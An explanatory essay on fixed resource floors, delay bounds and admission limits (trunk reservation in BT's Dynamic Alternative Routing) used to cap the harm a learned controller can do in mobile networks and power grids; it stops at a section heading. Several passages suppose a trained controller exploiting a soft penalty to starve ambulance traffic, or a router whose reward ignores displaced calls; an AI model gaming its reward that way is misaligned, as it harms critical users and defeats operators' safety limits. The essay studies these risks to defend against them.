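# Fixed resource floors that limit the harm a learned controller can do in critical infrastructure

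## Learned controllers and the idea of a fixed floor

A fixed resource floor is a rule that reserves a minimum amount of a shared resource for critical users, even if the program that normally allocates the resource would give them less. Telephone engineers and grid operators reserved capacity for important uses long before anyone trained a controller. Floors are relevant to AI safety because trained programs now make some of the moment-to-moment decisions in mobile networks, and a few in power grids, and nobody can test such a program in every situation it will encounter.

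A hypothetical mobile base station near a hospital has 100 physical resource blocks (PRBs) to assign in each short time slot. A PRB is the smallest unit of spectrum and time that a base station assigns to a user. Most of the traffic is video, but a few ambulances send patient data through the same station. A program trained by trial and error assigns the blocks. Its training rewarded the total amount of data delivered, so on a busy evening it can give nearly all of them to video. The operator has constrained the program with one fixed rule, which gives the ambulances a fifth of the capacity, 20 blocks, whenever they have that much data to send.

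### The terms, and what a floor is not

The trained program is a learned controller, a program that learns to make allocation decisions from data or by trial and error. The usual trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The 20 blocks are the floor, and the ambulances are the protected class, meaning the users for whom the operator keeps the floor.

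The rule fits on one line. Let *a* be the number of blocks that the controller assigns to the ambulances (the rule first clips any nonsensical output to the range 0 to 100), *d* the number they need in this slot, and *F* the floor of 20. The ambulances then receive

*x* = max(*a*, min(*d*, *F*))

and video gets at most 100 − *x*. Suppose the controller assigns 3 blocks to the ambulances and 97 to video. If the ambulances need 15, they get 15 and video drops to 85. If they need 30, they get 20, and ten blocks' worth of their data has to wait. Had the controller assigned them 28 in the first place, the rule would have changed nothing.

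Capacity set aside in this way is called a reservation. Here video may borrow the reserved blocks while the ambulances are not transmitting, though a stricter operator would leave them empty. Borrowing carries little risk in radio, because capacity is reassigned in each time slot. It is riskier in systems where a borrower holds capacity until it finishes, as a phone call does. In those systems the floor usually needs admission control, a rule that accepts or refuses new demand before it uses the resource.

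A floor of this kind is a hard constraint, meaning the system is built so that the limit is impossible to break while its stated assumptions hold. A soft constraint is a limit that a controller is trained or rewarded to respect but can break. Suppose training subtracts one point for each block the ambulances are short and adds 1.2 points for each extra block of video. Each block moved from the ambulances to video then raises the score by 0.2 points, so a well-trained controller will move them. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but the controller can still do it.

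People easily confuse floors with caps. If only two classes of traffic share 100 blocks, a cap of 80 on video has the same effect as a floor of 20 for ambulances. But if software updates are a third class, also capped at 80, video and updates can together fill all 100 blocks without either exceeding its cap, which leaves none for ambulances.

A fallback controller is a simpler program, or manual operation, that takes over when the learned one performs badly. Someone or something has to detect the problem first, and until the switch happens the ambulances get only what the learned controller leaves them. Human approval requires a person to accept the controller's output before it reaches the equipment. That works for decisions that can wait a few minutes, but a base station schedules in slots of about a millisecond or less, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. An operator can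 use all of these together with a floor.

### Where learned controllers act, advise or stay in the laboratory

Telecommunications has gone furthest. In November 2026 BT announced that it had installed an Ericsson program across its EE network in London, the first commercial use of that software by a UK operator according to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network* (2026). BT says average download throughput rose by 26%. According to TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE’s London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* (2026), the software uses live radio measurements to predict a suitable transmission rate for each phone. Its name, "AI-native Scheduler", is a little misleading here, because neither outlet describes it as dividing capacity among classes of user.

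The same product runs elsewhere. Ericsson (2026) reported large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live traffic in the United States in May, with a neural network doing the prediction, and Ericsson gave the improvement in download throughput as up to 15% over rule-based methods. Fifteen operators had tried or installed some part of Ericsson's wider set of AI radio features by mid-2026, on the count in TelecomTV's *Ericsson embeds AI in its RAN*. (RAN is the radio access network, the antennas, radios and processors that phones talk to.)

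Other live systems come closer to allocation. The network supplier Mavenir (2025) announced that reinforcement-learning agents were adjusting handover settings with no person in the loop at two operators in South Asia, each on more than 25 sites and 100 cells. Handover settings influence which cell serves a phone, and so which phones compete for the same capacity. The company claimed 40% to 60% fewer unstable handovers. Verizon is installing an Ericsson platform for AI-based network programs across the United States. It told TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) that it had already demonstrated AI traffic steering in a live environment.

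Scheduling, which decides who gets the blocks, is the step that matters most for the ambulance case. In an October release, Nokia (2026) said it was applying AI to scheduling and to the pairing of users who share the same radio resources, among other functions. Nokia (2026) had said in July that pilots of its platform would begin at the end of the year and commercial sales in 2027.

Nearly all these numbers come from the companies that sell or run the software, sometimes with little detail. T-Mobile gave no number when reporters asked how many sites had taken part in a separate trial of AI-managed antenna beams, according to TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* (2026). The protections around the software are even harder to judge. RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson AI in RAN* notes that Ericsson has published little about oversight or rollback for AI agents that act on a live network.

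Research designs are closer to the opening case than the products are. The scheduler in *Intent-based Radio Scheduler for RAN Slicing* (2025) learns to divide radio resources among slices, which are logical networks that share a mobile network's equipment but have their own service targets. The researchers scored it in ten network scenarios. In the scenario with the hardest start, an agent trained from scratch averaged a reward of about −1,098 over the first 100 episodes, compared with about −14 over all episodes. A controller that learned on a working network would go through that early period while serving real users.

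*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) trains a program to connect three simulated phones to three simulated base stations, with a reward based on the users' quality of experience. Even this small instance is hard to solve exactly, according to the paper.

In the electricity sector, learned systems usually advise human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives control-room staff insights and recommendations. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, takes the same position. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We’re not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." National Grid's project with Air Space Intelligence (2026) also only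 makes recommendations to planners and operators.

Utilities still approach fully autonomous optimization cautiously, but there are some closed-loop cases, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a review for Idaho National Laboratory by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025). Entergy Louisiana's system uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. On the customer's side of the meter, RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and other AI that shifts consumption to cheaper hours. Stewart and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for the core tasks of grid control (e.g., balancing generation, dispatching batteries, switching lines) as a subject of research. Public money is still going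 into work at the research stage. Several of the 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 concern grid operations, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

The transport evidence is much weaker. Air Space Intelligence claims that its platform "manages" over 40% of US air traffic at major airlines. The claim is one line in a supplier's press release about a different industry, and it is unclear whether the software issues routes or suggests them to dispatchers. Researchers have trained many reinforcement-learning controllers for road signals, mostly on simulated junctions. None of this shows that a learned controller divides road or track time among users in regular service.

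### The argument for putting a rule underneath

The case for floors is that an engineer can check them, whereas testing a learned controller on every possible input is impractical. Each phone in the three-station simulator observes 13 numbers, three of which record whether it is connected to each station. If the other ten could take just 100 values each, there would be 8 × 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 25,000 years. Testing every case would be even harder for a working base station, which has far more users and whose state depends on the controller's previous actions.

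Verification tools can prove some properties of small neural networks over whole regions of inputs, without checking every input. But the proof covers only the version of the network that was verified, so an operator who retrains the network has to verify it again.

Grid engineers have run into the same difficulty. Stewart and colleagues list as an operational risk that there is no standardized way to test AI for safe use on the grid under all scenarios, which makes certification hard. The problem is worst for emergencies, which are rare in the training data, and RAND's researchers warn that AI could make erratic decisions in those conditions.

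The rule from the ambulance case is one line long, and a person can check it by hand. For any value of *a*, *x* is at least min(*d*, *F*). The shortfall of the protected class, *d* − *x*, is therefore zero when the ambulances need 20 blocks or fewer, and at most *d* − *F* when they need more. This bound holds however the controller was trained, even if an attacker has tampered with the training data.

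The claim to test is therefore that a fixed rule bounds the harm to the protected class without any assumption about the controller. This is a strong claim, but it covers only one kind of harm, a shortfall in blocks during one slot. Bounding how long a message waits would require a further argument about how quickly data arrives. The claim also assumes that the station really has 100 blocks, that it recognises ambulance traffic, and that no other instruction to the equipment can override the rule.

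The unit in which the floor is set also matters. How much data a block carries depends on the transmission rate, which the Ericsson software in London predicts. If a learned program sets the rate for the ambulances as well, they can hold all 20 of their blocks and still get too little data through, because the floor guarantees only the number of blocks.

A fixed floor protects only the users it covers. RAND's researchers worry that a system built to maximize grid performance might divert energy from older, less efficient homes. A floor for hospitals would not help those homes, and in a shortage it could leave less energy for them.

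One alternative is to make the controller itself safer. Stewart and colleagues describe training on realistic simulators with safety constraints built into the learning, though they note that this depends on good models of the grid, which are themselves a problem at present. They also describe hybrids in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. A floor is about the simplest hybrid of this kind. It can be combined with better training, which reduces how often the floor has to intervene. A floor does sacrifice some efficiency. In the slot where the ambulances needed 15 blocks, video lost 12 of the 97 it would otherwise have had.

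### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on AI in such systems comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). They wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2025) announced the release on 3 December. The advice covers operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies give dams, wastewater treatment and automated vehicle traffic flow as examples, but do not mention mobile base stations.

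CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners tell operators to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. They leave each operator to choose the figures. They also want failsafe mechanisms (fallback controllers, in the terms used above) that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control.

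They advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. Where AI influences control directly, they urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A fixed floor would address this weakness of human oversight in fast systems.

Their bluntest warning is that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They consider these models unreliable because one can fabricate a plausible but false answer that then reaches the person who has to act. The advice is less relevant to the opening case, where the controller is a trained scheduler and no language model is involved.

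The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty. It also sets no resource floors. The closest it comes is a fictional example about generator maintenance, which caps one activity, data collection, at 80% of network bandwidth. The agencies recommend safe operating bounds for devices, and an operator could include a floor among them. But they present those bounds as a way to detect drift and security risks, and they name no minimum for any class of user.

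## How a reserved rate yields a delay guarantee under load

The rule at the base station guarantees the ambulances up to 20 blocks in each slot, but it does not yet limit how long a message waits. Engineers can derive that limit with network calculus, a method for computing the longest possible delay and the largest possible queue from a limit on the data that arrives and a limit on the service it receives. Cruz (1991), in *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation*, developed the theory for packet networks without using probabilities, assuming only that each user's data obeys a limit on its bursts. Such worst-case reasoning suits a learned controller because engineers rarely have a trustworthy probability model of its decisions.

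*Network Calculus*, a textbook by Le Boudec and Thiran (2022), gives the full derivation. The method is still current, and Geyer (2025) teaches it at the Technical University of Munich in *Quality-of-Service and Network Calculus* as a way to compute worst-case latencies. For a single link, the argument needs only a few lines of algebra.

### The limit on what arrives

No station can guarantee a delay to users who may send any amount of data. The usual limit is a token bucket. Tokens worth one bit each drip into a bucket at a rate *r*, the bucket holds at most *b* of them, and every bit that enters the network uses one up. The bucket may be full at the start of an interval, and *ru* more tokens arrive over the next *u* seconds, so the users can send at most

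*b* + *ru*

bits in that interval. The limit applies to every interval, wherever it starts. Suppose the ambulances have *r* = 6 Mbit/s and *b* = 100 kbit. They can then send at most 160 kbit in any 10 milliseconds and 6.1 Mbit in any second.

The network also needs a policy for data that arrives when the bucket has run out of tokens. Le Boudec and Thiran describe networks that discard the excess, mark it to be dropped first, or hold it in a buffer until enough tokens arrive. Buffering only moves the wait to a point before the station, which is why Parekh and Gallager (1993), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, treat the delay in the bucket separately from the delay in the network. A network guarantee of a few milliseconds covers only the time after the message leaves the bucket.

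### What the floor adds

The other limit is a service curve, a lower bound on the work a system does for one class in any interval of a given length, provided the class has work waiting. The curve for a floor has two parameters, a latency *T* during which the class may receive nothing and a minimum rate *R* at which it is served afterward.

Both *R* and *T* follow from the one-line rule. Suppose each slot lasts half a millisecond and each block carries 250 bits. Twenty blocks per slot then give *R* = 10 Mbit/s, a fifth of the station's 50 Mbit/s. A message that just misses the start of a slot waits half a millisecond for the next one, which takes another half millisecond to deliver it, so *T* is 1 ms.

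Let *A*(*t*) be all the ambulance data that has arrived by time *t*, and *S*(*t*) all that the station has delivered. For every *t* there is then an earlier moment *s* with

*S*(*t*) ≥ *A*(*s*) + *R*(*t* − *s* − *T*)

where the last term counts as zero if it is negative. Here *s* is the start of the last completed slot that cleared everything waiting when it began. Each completed slot since then has left some data behind, and under the rule that can happen only if the slot carried at least 20 blocks for the ambulances.

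The controller's choices do not appear in this inequality. Any blocks the controller assigns beyond the floor can only increase *S*(*t*). Le Boudec and Thiran prove a general version for a link whose capacity for one class varies over time. If the capacity in every interval is at least the amount given by a fixed curve, that curve is a valid service curve, however the capacity varies above it.

### The two bounds

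Both limits can be plotted on one graph, with interval length on the horizontal axis and amount of data on the vertical axis. The arrival line starts at height *b* and rises with slope *r*. The service line stays at zero until *T* and then rises with slope *R*. The largest vertical gap between the lines is the largest possible queue, and the largest horizontal gap is the longest possible delay.

Take the queue first. It holds *A*(*t*) − *S*(*t*). Write *u* for *t* − *s*, the time since the moment *s*. At most *b* + *ru* bits have arrived in that time, and at least *R*(*u* − *T*) have left, so the queue is at most

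*b* + *ru* − *R*(*u* − *T*)

once *u* exceeds *T*. Up to that point nothing need have left, and the queue can grow to *b* + *rT*. Afterwards the bound falls, or at worst stays level, as long as *r* is no greater than *R*. The queue therefore never exceeds *b* + *rT*.

To bound the delay, suppose a message arrives at time *t*. By the service inequality, the station has delivered at least *A*(*s*) + *R*(*t* − *s*) + *b* bits by time *t* + *T* + *b*/*R*. (If *s* is later than *t*, the station has already delivered the message.) The token bucket allowed at most *A*(*s*) + *r*(*t* − *s*) + *b* bits to arrive by time *t*. Since *r* ≤ *R*, the station has delivered everything that arrived by time *t*, including the message, so the delay is at most *T* + *b*/*R*.

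With the ambulances' numbers, the delay is at most 1 ms + 100 kbit ÷ 10 Mbit/s = 11 ms. The queue is at most 100 kbit + 6 Mbit/s × 1 ms = 106 kbit, or about 13 kilobytes. Both bounds can be reached in the two-line model. If the whole 100 kbit arrives at once and service starts as late as the curve allows, the last bit of that burst leaves after exactly 11 ms. Another 6 kbit can arrive during the first millisecond, which brings the queue to 106 kbit.

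The delay formula does not include the average rate *r*. Ambulances that average 2 Mbit/s have the same 11 ms guarantee as those that average 9 Mbit/s, because the burst determines the worst case. Doubling the floor to 20 Mbit/s would cut the delay bound to 6 ms and leave the queue bound at 106 kbit.

The order of messages within the protected class is the one decision that still matters, because the delay bound assumes first in, first out. If the learned controller picks which ambulance goes first, it can keep one message waiting while newer ones go ahead. The backlog bound still holds, and that message's delay is still limited. At most *b* + *ru* bits arrive in *u* seconds and at least *R*(*u* − *T*) leave, so departures catch up with arrivals by *u* = (*b* + *RT*)/(*R* − *r*), which is 27.5 ms here. But if the ambulances averaged 9.9 Mbit/s, the same formula would give 1.1 seconds, so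 a floor with little headroom gives much weaker protection against bad ordering.

Messages usually cross more than one link. If the data passes through a second link with the same floor and latency, the two service curves can be combined before computing the delay, as a tutorial from EPFL (2019) shows. The latencies then add up but the burst counts only once, giving a bound of 2 ms + 10 ms = 12 ms. Adding separate bounds gives 11 ms for the first link and 11.6 ms for the second, where the burst may have grown to 106 kbit, or 22.6 ms in all. This total is too pessimistic because a burst that waited at the first link reaches the second already spread out, and one that passed the first quickly waits only at the second.

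*A generalized processor sharing approach to flow control in integrated services networks* (Parekh and Gallager, 1994), a sequel on whole networks, derives bounds for a class that do not depend on how other classes behave, even when token buckets limit only some of them. Finding the exact worst-case delay in a large network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, according to Tabatabaee's (2023) thesis on networks for safety-critical uses. Engineers therefore compute an upper bound, which may be well above any delay that can occur.

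### When demand exceeds the floor

Everything so far assumes that *r* is no greater than *R*. If a major accident raises the ambulances' traffic to 12 Mbit/s and the controller gives them nothing beyond the floor, the gap between the two lines on the graph grows without limit, and so do both bounds.

The queue grows by 2 Mbit every second. After a minute it holds about 120 Mbit, which takes 12 seconds to send at the floor rate, so a message arriving then waits 12 seconds. If traffic then drops back to 6 Mbit/s, the floor leaves 4 Mbit/s for the backlog, which clears in another 30 seconds. These figures assume that the station can store about 15 megabytes of waiting data. With a smaller buffer, it would start losing messages.

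The floor still delivers five-sixths of the data, but in a first-in, first-out queue every message is late, including the few that matter most. Refusing new demand before it joins the queue would keep the admitted messages within their delay bound.

A brief overload causes much less delay. Three seconds of traffic at 12 Mbit/s leaves about 6 Mbit in the queue, which means a wait of roughly 0.6 seconds. The length of an emergency therefore matters as much as its peak when an operator sets the floor.

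### Schedulers that deliver the rate

Base stations assign blocks, but most links in a network send packets of varying length one after another. A scheduler on such a link has to provide the reserved rate by choosing which packet goes next.

The idealised solution is generalised processor sharing, or GPS, which treats data as a fluid and serves all waiting classes at once. Each class *i* has a weight φ*ᵢ*. While class *i* has data waiting, it receives at least φ*ᵢ*/φ*ⱼ* times as much service as any other class *j*. Adding this up over all classes shows that class *i* receives at least the fraction φ*ᵢ*/Σφ*ⱼ* of the link. With a weight of 1 for ambulances and 4 for video, the ambulances have a floor of 10 Mbit/s on a 50 Mbit/s link. When video has nothing to send, the ambulances can use all 50 Mbit/s.

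Parekh and Gallager point out that when a class has a reserved rate, the delay of its newly arrived data depends on how much data that class already has waiting, not on the queues or arrivals of other classes. A single first-come, first-served queue lacks this property, because a burst of video that arrives first can delay an ambulance message.

A weight guarantees a fixed rate only while the total weight stays fixed. If someone adds a class for software updates with a weight of 5, the total rises from 5 to 10 and the ambulances' floor falls to 5 Mbit/s, which is less than they send. An operator can let a learned controller choose the weights of the other classes, but a fixed rule must keep their sum at 4 or below.

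A real link cannot send fractions of many packets at once, as the ideal fluid scheme does. Packet-by-packet GPS, also known as weighted fair queueing, calculates when each waiting packet would finish under the fluid scheme and sends the one that would finish first. Demers, Keshav and Shenker proposed it before Parekh and Gallager analysed it.

Parekh and Gallager proved that every packet finishes no later than its GPS finish time plus the time the link needs to send one maximum-length packet. The extra delay arises because the scheduler must choose a packet before later ones arrive. In one of their examples, a link that sends one unit of data per unit of time starts sending a packet of length 3 at time 0, when no other packet is waiting. A short packet from another class arrives at time 1. GPS would have finished the short packet at time 3, but the real link finishes it at time 4. On the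 50 Mbit/s link, a maximum-length packet of 12,000 bits adds at most 0.24 ms. The ambulances' delay bound would be 10.24 ms, with this delay replacing *T*.

The bound limits only how far a class can fall behind its GPS schedule. Parekh and Gallager show that no fixed number of packets limits how far it can get ahead. This does not matter much for a floor, since early service does not make a packet late, but it can make traffic arrive in larger bursts at the next link.

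Deficit round robin is simpler than weighted fair queueing because it doesn't have to track the imaginary fluid system as packets come and go. The scheduler visits the classes in turn and adds a fixed allowance, the quantum, to a counter for each class that has packets waiting. The class sends packets until the next one is larger than what is left in the counter, then carries the remainder over to the following round. A quantum of 12,000 bits for ambulances and 48,000 for video again gives the ambulances a fifth of the link. A separate tutorial, EPFL (2019), gives a service curve for deficit round robin of the same form as the floor's, with a latency followed by a rate. The class's share of the quanta sets the rate. A full round here takes about 1.2 ms. Multiplying both quanta by ten would keep the shares the same but stretch the round to 12 ms.

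A time-gated schedule opens a gate for each class at fixed times in a repeating cycle. If the ambulances have the 50 Mbit/s link to themselves for 1 ms in every 5 ms, they get an average of 10 Mbit/s and never wait more than 4 ms for their gate to open. Such a schedule is easy to check because the times are set in advance, but it can waste capacity because the link may stand idle when a class does not need its window. Parekh and Gallager make a similar criticism of Stop-and-Go queueing, an older scheme based on fixed time frames, in which a packet may wait up to two frames even when no other class is sending.

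### Strict priority protects only the top class

Strict priority is simpler still, and better for the ambulances than a floor. The link always sends ambulance data before anything else. Le Boudec and Thiran show that the top class receives the full rate of the link after waiting for at most one lower-priority packet already being sent. On the 50 Mbit/s link, the delay bound for ambulance data would be about 2.2 ms, compared with 10.24 ms under weighted fair queueing.

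The service left for the other classes depends on how much the top class sends. If the token bucket limits ambulance traffic to 6 Mbit/s with bursts of 100 kbit, video still has a guaranteed 44 Mbit/s after a latency of about 2.3 ms. Without that limit, video has no guarantee, because a faulty device that marks its data as ambulance traffic and sends 50 Mbit/s or more takes the whole link. In this condition, called starvation, video waits indefinitely because the scheduler never serves it.

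Under weighted fair queueing, the device could still overwhelm the ambulances' own share, but video would keep its 40 Mbit/s. Priority with a reliable cap on the top class is reasonable when only one class is critical and it needs a very short delay. When several classes each need some service, separate floors avoid having to rank them.

### Why a share needs a time scale

A floor of "five per cent of the capacity" is incomplete unless it states the period over which the five per cent is counted. Shin and Lee made the period explicit in *Compositional Real-Time Scheduling Framework with Periodic Model* (2008), which deals with processor time shared among software components. They had first set out their periodic model in *Periodic Resource Model for Compositional Real-Time Guarantees* (2003). In every period of length Π, a component receives the processor for a total time Θ. The model does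 not fix when in the period that time falls.

Linux has traditionally reserved 50 ms of each second for ordinary programs. A program may receive its 50 ms at the very start of one second and at the very end of the next. Between the two it waits 1.9 seconds, 950 ms in each second, even though the scheduler has met the reservation both times. In general, when a program is guaranteed Θ of running time in every period Π, the longest gap is 2(Π − Θ).

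Shin and Lee give a straight-line lower bound on the processor time in any interval of length *t*:

(Θ/Π) × (*t* − 2(Π − Θ))

or zero if this is negative. It has the same form as the ambulances' service curve. The rate is Θ/Π and the latency is 2(Π − Θ), so the delay and backlog formulas apply unchanged. A reservation of 0.5 ms in every 10 ms is also five per cent, but its longest gap is 19 ms. The time-gated link avoids half of this gap by putting its window at the same point in every cycle.

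Short periods add overhead because the processor has to switch between components more often. Shin and Lee leave this overhead out of their analysis by assuming that interrupting a task takes no processor time.

The period also affects how large the reservation has to be. In one of Shin and Lee's examples, two tasks need 7 units of time in every 50 and 9 in every 75, which together take 26% of the processor. With a reservation period of 10 units, meeting every deadline requires reserving 28% if the component always runs the task with the nearest deadline, or 35% if it always favours the task that repeats more often. If an operator reserved only 26%, the tasks would miss deadlines under either rule.

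Averages cause a different problem if the scheduler counts a class's extra service against it later. Parekh and Gallager show this with virtual clock multiplexing, which stamps packets according to each class's agreed rate. In their example, two classes are each entitled to half of a link that sends one packet per second. The first class sends a packet every second for 900 seconds while the second sends nothing, so the first takes only capacity that would otherwise have gone unused. The second class then starts sending at the same speed, and the link serves 450 of its packets before returning to the first class. The first class gets nothing for about 450 seconds, even though it is entitled to half the link.

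Under a rule like this, a learned controller could harm the ambulances by giving them idle blocks for several minutes, because they could then get nothing when video traffic returned. Packet-by-packet GPS would have alternated between the two classes from second 900 on. The base station's rule is also safe because it keeps no record of past allocations. Ambulances that received 28 blocks in the last slot can still claim 20 in the next.

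### The most the protected class can lack

The limit on the shortfall in a single slot carries over to sustained rates. If the class needs to send at a rate *d*, then apart from the short waits already computed, the rate it lacks is at most

max(0, *d* − *R*)

With a floor of 10 Mbit/s, ambulances that need 6 Mbit/s have no shortfall, and ambulances that need 12 Mbit/s are short by at most 2 Mbit/s. A controller that never gives the ambulances more than it must will leave them short by the full 2 Mbit/s in the second case, so only a larger floor can improve the guarantee.

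Delay keeps growing for as long as the rate shortfall lasts, so limiting the size of the shortfall does not limit delay. To limit delay, an operator has to keep *d* at or below *R*, or make sure that it exceeds *R* only briefly.

The base station's floor is set in blocks, so *R* also falls when reception is poor. If each block carries only 125 bits, the 20 blocks deliver 5 Mbit/s. Ambulances that need 6 Mbit/s are then 1 Mbit/s short, so the 11 ms guarantee no longer applies.

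The controller can allocate all capacity above the floor. On the 50 Mbit/s link, that is 40 Mbit/s when the ambulances use their whole reservation, and 44 Mbit/s when they need only 6 Mbit/s and other traffic may borrow the unused 4 Mbit/s. The controller can use this capacity to serve video well or to give the ambulances more than their minimum during an emergency, but it can also leave video with no capacity.

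## Admission limits that hold against any routing decision

The 11 ms delay bound for ambulance messages assumed a limit on total ambulance traffic, so it depends on how many ambulances share the floor. Suppose each ambulance has its own token bucket, with a rate of 300 kbit/s and a burst of 5 kbit. Twenty ambulances then add up to the 6 Mbit/s and 100 kbit used earlier. A twenty-first raises the total burst to 105 kbit and the delay bound to 11.5 ms. With thirty-four ambulances, the total rate is 10.2 Mbit/s, which exceeds the 10 Mbit/s floor, so all of them lose the guarantee.

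A reserved rate therefore needs a limit on who may use it. To keep the 11 ms bound, the station has to refuse the twenty-first ambulance or carry its data as ordinary traffic.

Telephone networks had a harder version of this problem because a call holds a circuit (the capacity for one call on a link between two exchanges) until somebody hangs up, often minutes later. The network can protect important calls only when it accepts or refuses a new one. Telephone engineers also let automatic programs choose the routes, and they worked out an admission rule that limits the damage those choices can do.

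### Routing by trial and error at British Telecom

At the end of March 1996, British Telecom (BT) began using Dynamic Alternative Routing (DAR) in its UK trunk network, which had main exchanges in about 60 cities (University of Cambridge, *Dynamic Alternative Routing*). *Call routing in telephone networks* (Gibbens and Turner, 1997) explains the scheme and the sudden changes it had to handle, such as a televised phone-in vote or a digger cutting a cable.

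The exchange first tries to send a call from Leeds to Bristol over the direct link. If every circuit on that link is busy, it tries a detour through one other city, the one it has stored, say Derby. If the detour works, the exchange keeps Derby for the next call that needs a detour. If it fails, the caller hears the engaged tone and the exchange picks another city at random for next time.

This favours the better detours without measuring them. Suppose 2% of calls through Derby fail and 10% of calls through York do. Each time the exchange picks Derby, it keeps using it for 50 calls on average, compared with 10 for York, so Derby gets five times as many calls. Kelly gives the general result in *Modelling communication networks, present and future*. If the exchange picks each city equally often, the share of detoured calls sent through a city, multiplied by the failure rate there, is the same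 for every city.

DAR learns by trial and error. It has no training data and no model of the network, and it stores only the name of a third city for each pair of cities. It is much simpler than today's trained models, but as with those models, its designers could not list in advance the routes it would choose.

### How detours can jam a network

A detour through Derby takes one circuit between Leeds and Derby and another between Derby and Bristol. This does no harm on a quiet evening, but on a busy one the detoured call may take the last circuit between Leeds and Derby. The next caller from Leeds to Derby then needs a detour too, which takes two more circuits elsewhere. Gibbens and Turner point out that a network in which most calls take detours can carry only about half as many calls.

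In *Bistability in Communication Networks*, Gibbens, Hunt and Kelly analysed this effect for a network where a link of *C* circuits joins every pair of exchanges. Direct calls arrive at random on each link with an average load of *A* erlangs, so *A* calls would be in progress on average if the link never refused any. If a call's direct link is full, the network tries one detour, chosen at random.

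Let *B* be the blocking probability of a link, the share of calls it refuses because no circuit is open to them. Calls then overflow from each link at rate *AB*, and each one asks two other links for a circuit. A link can take the call only if the other link on the detour also has room, which has probability 1 − *B*. The detoured load on a link is therefore 2*AB*(1 − *B*). Erlang's formula, which dates from 1917, gives the blocking probability *E*(*A*, *C*) of a single link with load *A*. Putting the total load into it gives

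*B* = *E*(*A* + 2*AB*(1 − *B*), *C*)

On large links this equation has three solutions over a narrow range of loads. The lowest and highest are stable, and the network drifts away from the one in the middle.

The arithmetic is simplest for very large links. With a direct load of 95% of capacity, the same demand and equipment can produce two stable states. In one, almost no link is ever full and practically every call goes direct. In the other, each link is full about 21% of the time, direct calls fill about 75% of the circuits, detoured calls fill the other 25%, and the network loses about 8% of all calls. Between them is an unstable state in which each link is full about 7% of the time. A shock that pushes this figure well above 7% can leave the network stuck in the bad state after the shock has passed.

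Pollett explains in *Modelling Bistability in Telecommunications Networks* that the bad state lasts because accepted calls seldom get their first-choice route. Detoured calls take up more circuits than they need, which makes the next calls more likely to need a detour too.

Detours can increase the number of lost calls even without a second state. With 120 circuits per link, a load of 115 erlangs and one detour per call, Gibbens and colleagues found that the network lost 12% of its calls, compared with 5% without detours. Kelly (1989), in *Fixed Point Models of Loss Networks*, calculated how many later calls are lost when a link of the same size accepts one more direct call. The number peaks at nearly two, at a load of about 107 erlangs. He adds that simulations suggest the peak is real, but lower and broader than calculated.

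Letting each call try more detours makes matters worse. If calls may try up to five, the 120-circuit network already has two stable states at 100 erlangs. In one run at 100.5 erlangs, the network stayed near the high-blocking state for a while and then dropped to the low one. Gibbens and colleagues estimate that the average time before such a drop grows exponentially with the number of links, so a large network could stay jammed for a very long time.

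Olesker-Taylor (2020), in *Metastability in Loss Networks with Dynamic Alternative Routing*, proved much of this for a close approximation of the model with large links. When each call may try one detour and the load is between about 93.7% and 100% of capacity, the time it takes for the effect of the network's starting state to fade grows exponentially with the number of links. At other loads, it grows only logarithmically. Allowing more detours per call lowers the load at which exponential growth begins. With five detours, that load is about 76% of capacity, according to the equations for very large links.

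This can happen even when the router works correctly. Each detour connects a call that would otherwise fail, but displaces later calls elsewhere in the network. A learned router could easily develop the same behavior if its reward counts every call it connects but ignores the calls it displaces.

### Keeping the last circuits for direct calls

The remedy is trunk reservation. A link accepts a direct call whenever any circuit is free, but it accepts a detoured call only if more than *r* circuits are free. Suppose a link has 100 circuits and *r* is 10. With 92 calls in progress, the link has 8 free circuits, so it accepts direct calls and refuses detoured ones. A detoured call must pass this test on both of its links.

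The rule stops detours on a link before the link is full, which breaks the feedback. Olesker-Taylor proved that a large enough reserve removes the second state, and that the reserve needed depends only on the ratio of load to capacity, not on the size or number of links. Gibbens and Turner suggest that reserving room for about half a dozen calls may be enough on a link that carries several hundred.

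This small reserve reduces performance only slightly. Kelly's lecture cites a proof that, in symmetric networks with many exchanges, trunk reservation comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss that any dynamic routing scheme can achieve without moving calls already in progress.

*A Taxonomy of Rerouting in Circuit-Switched Networks*, by Wong, Chan and Yum, reports earlier findings that a network can stay stable without any reserve if it moves detoured calls in progress back to their direct links when circuits become free. This may use the circuits better, but stability then depends on the router moving the calls back in time, whereas a reserve works even if the router does nothing useful.

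The reserve also works with other routers. *State dependent routing on symmetric loss networks with trunk reservations* (1990), a Bell Labs paper prompted by AT&T's plans for real-time routing, studies a method that sends each detour over the least busy links but still keeps the last few circuits on every link for direct traffic.

### Choosing the reserve for the worst case

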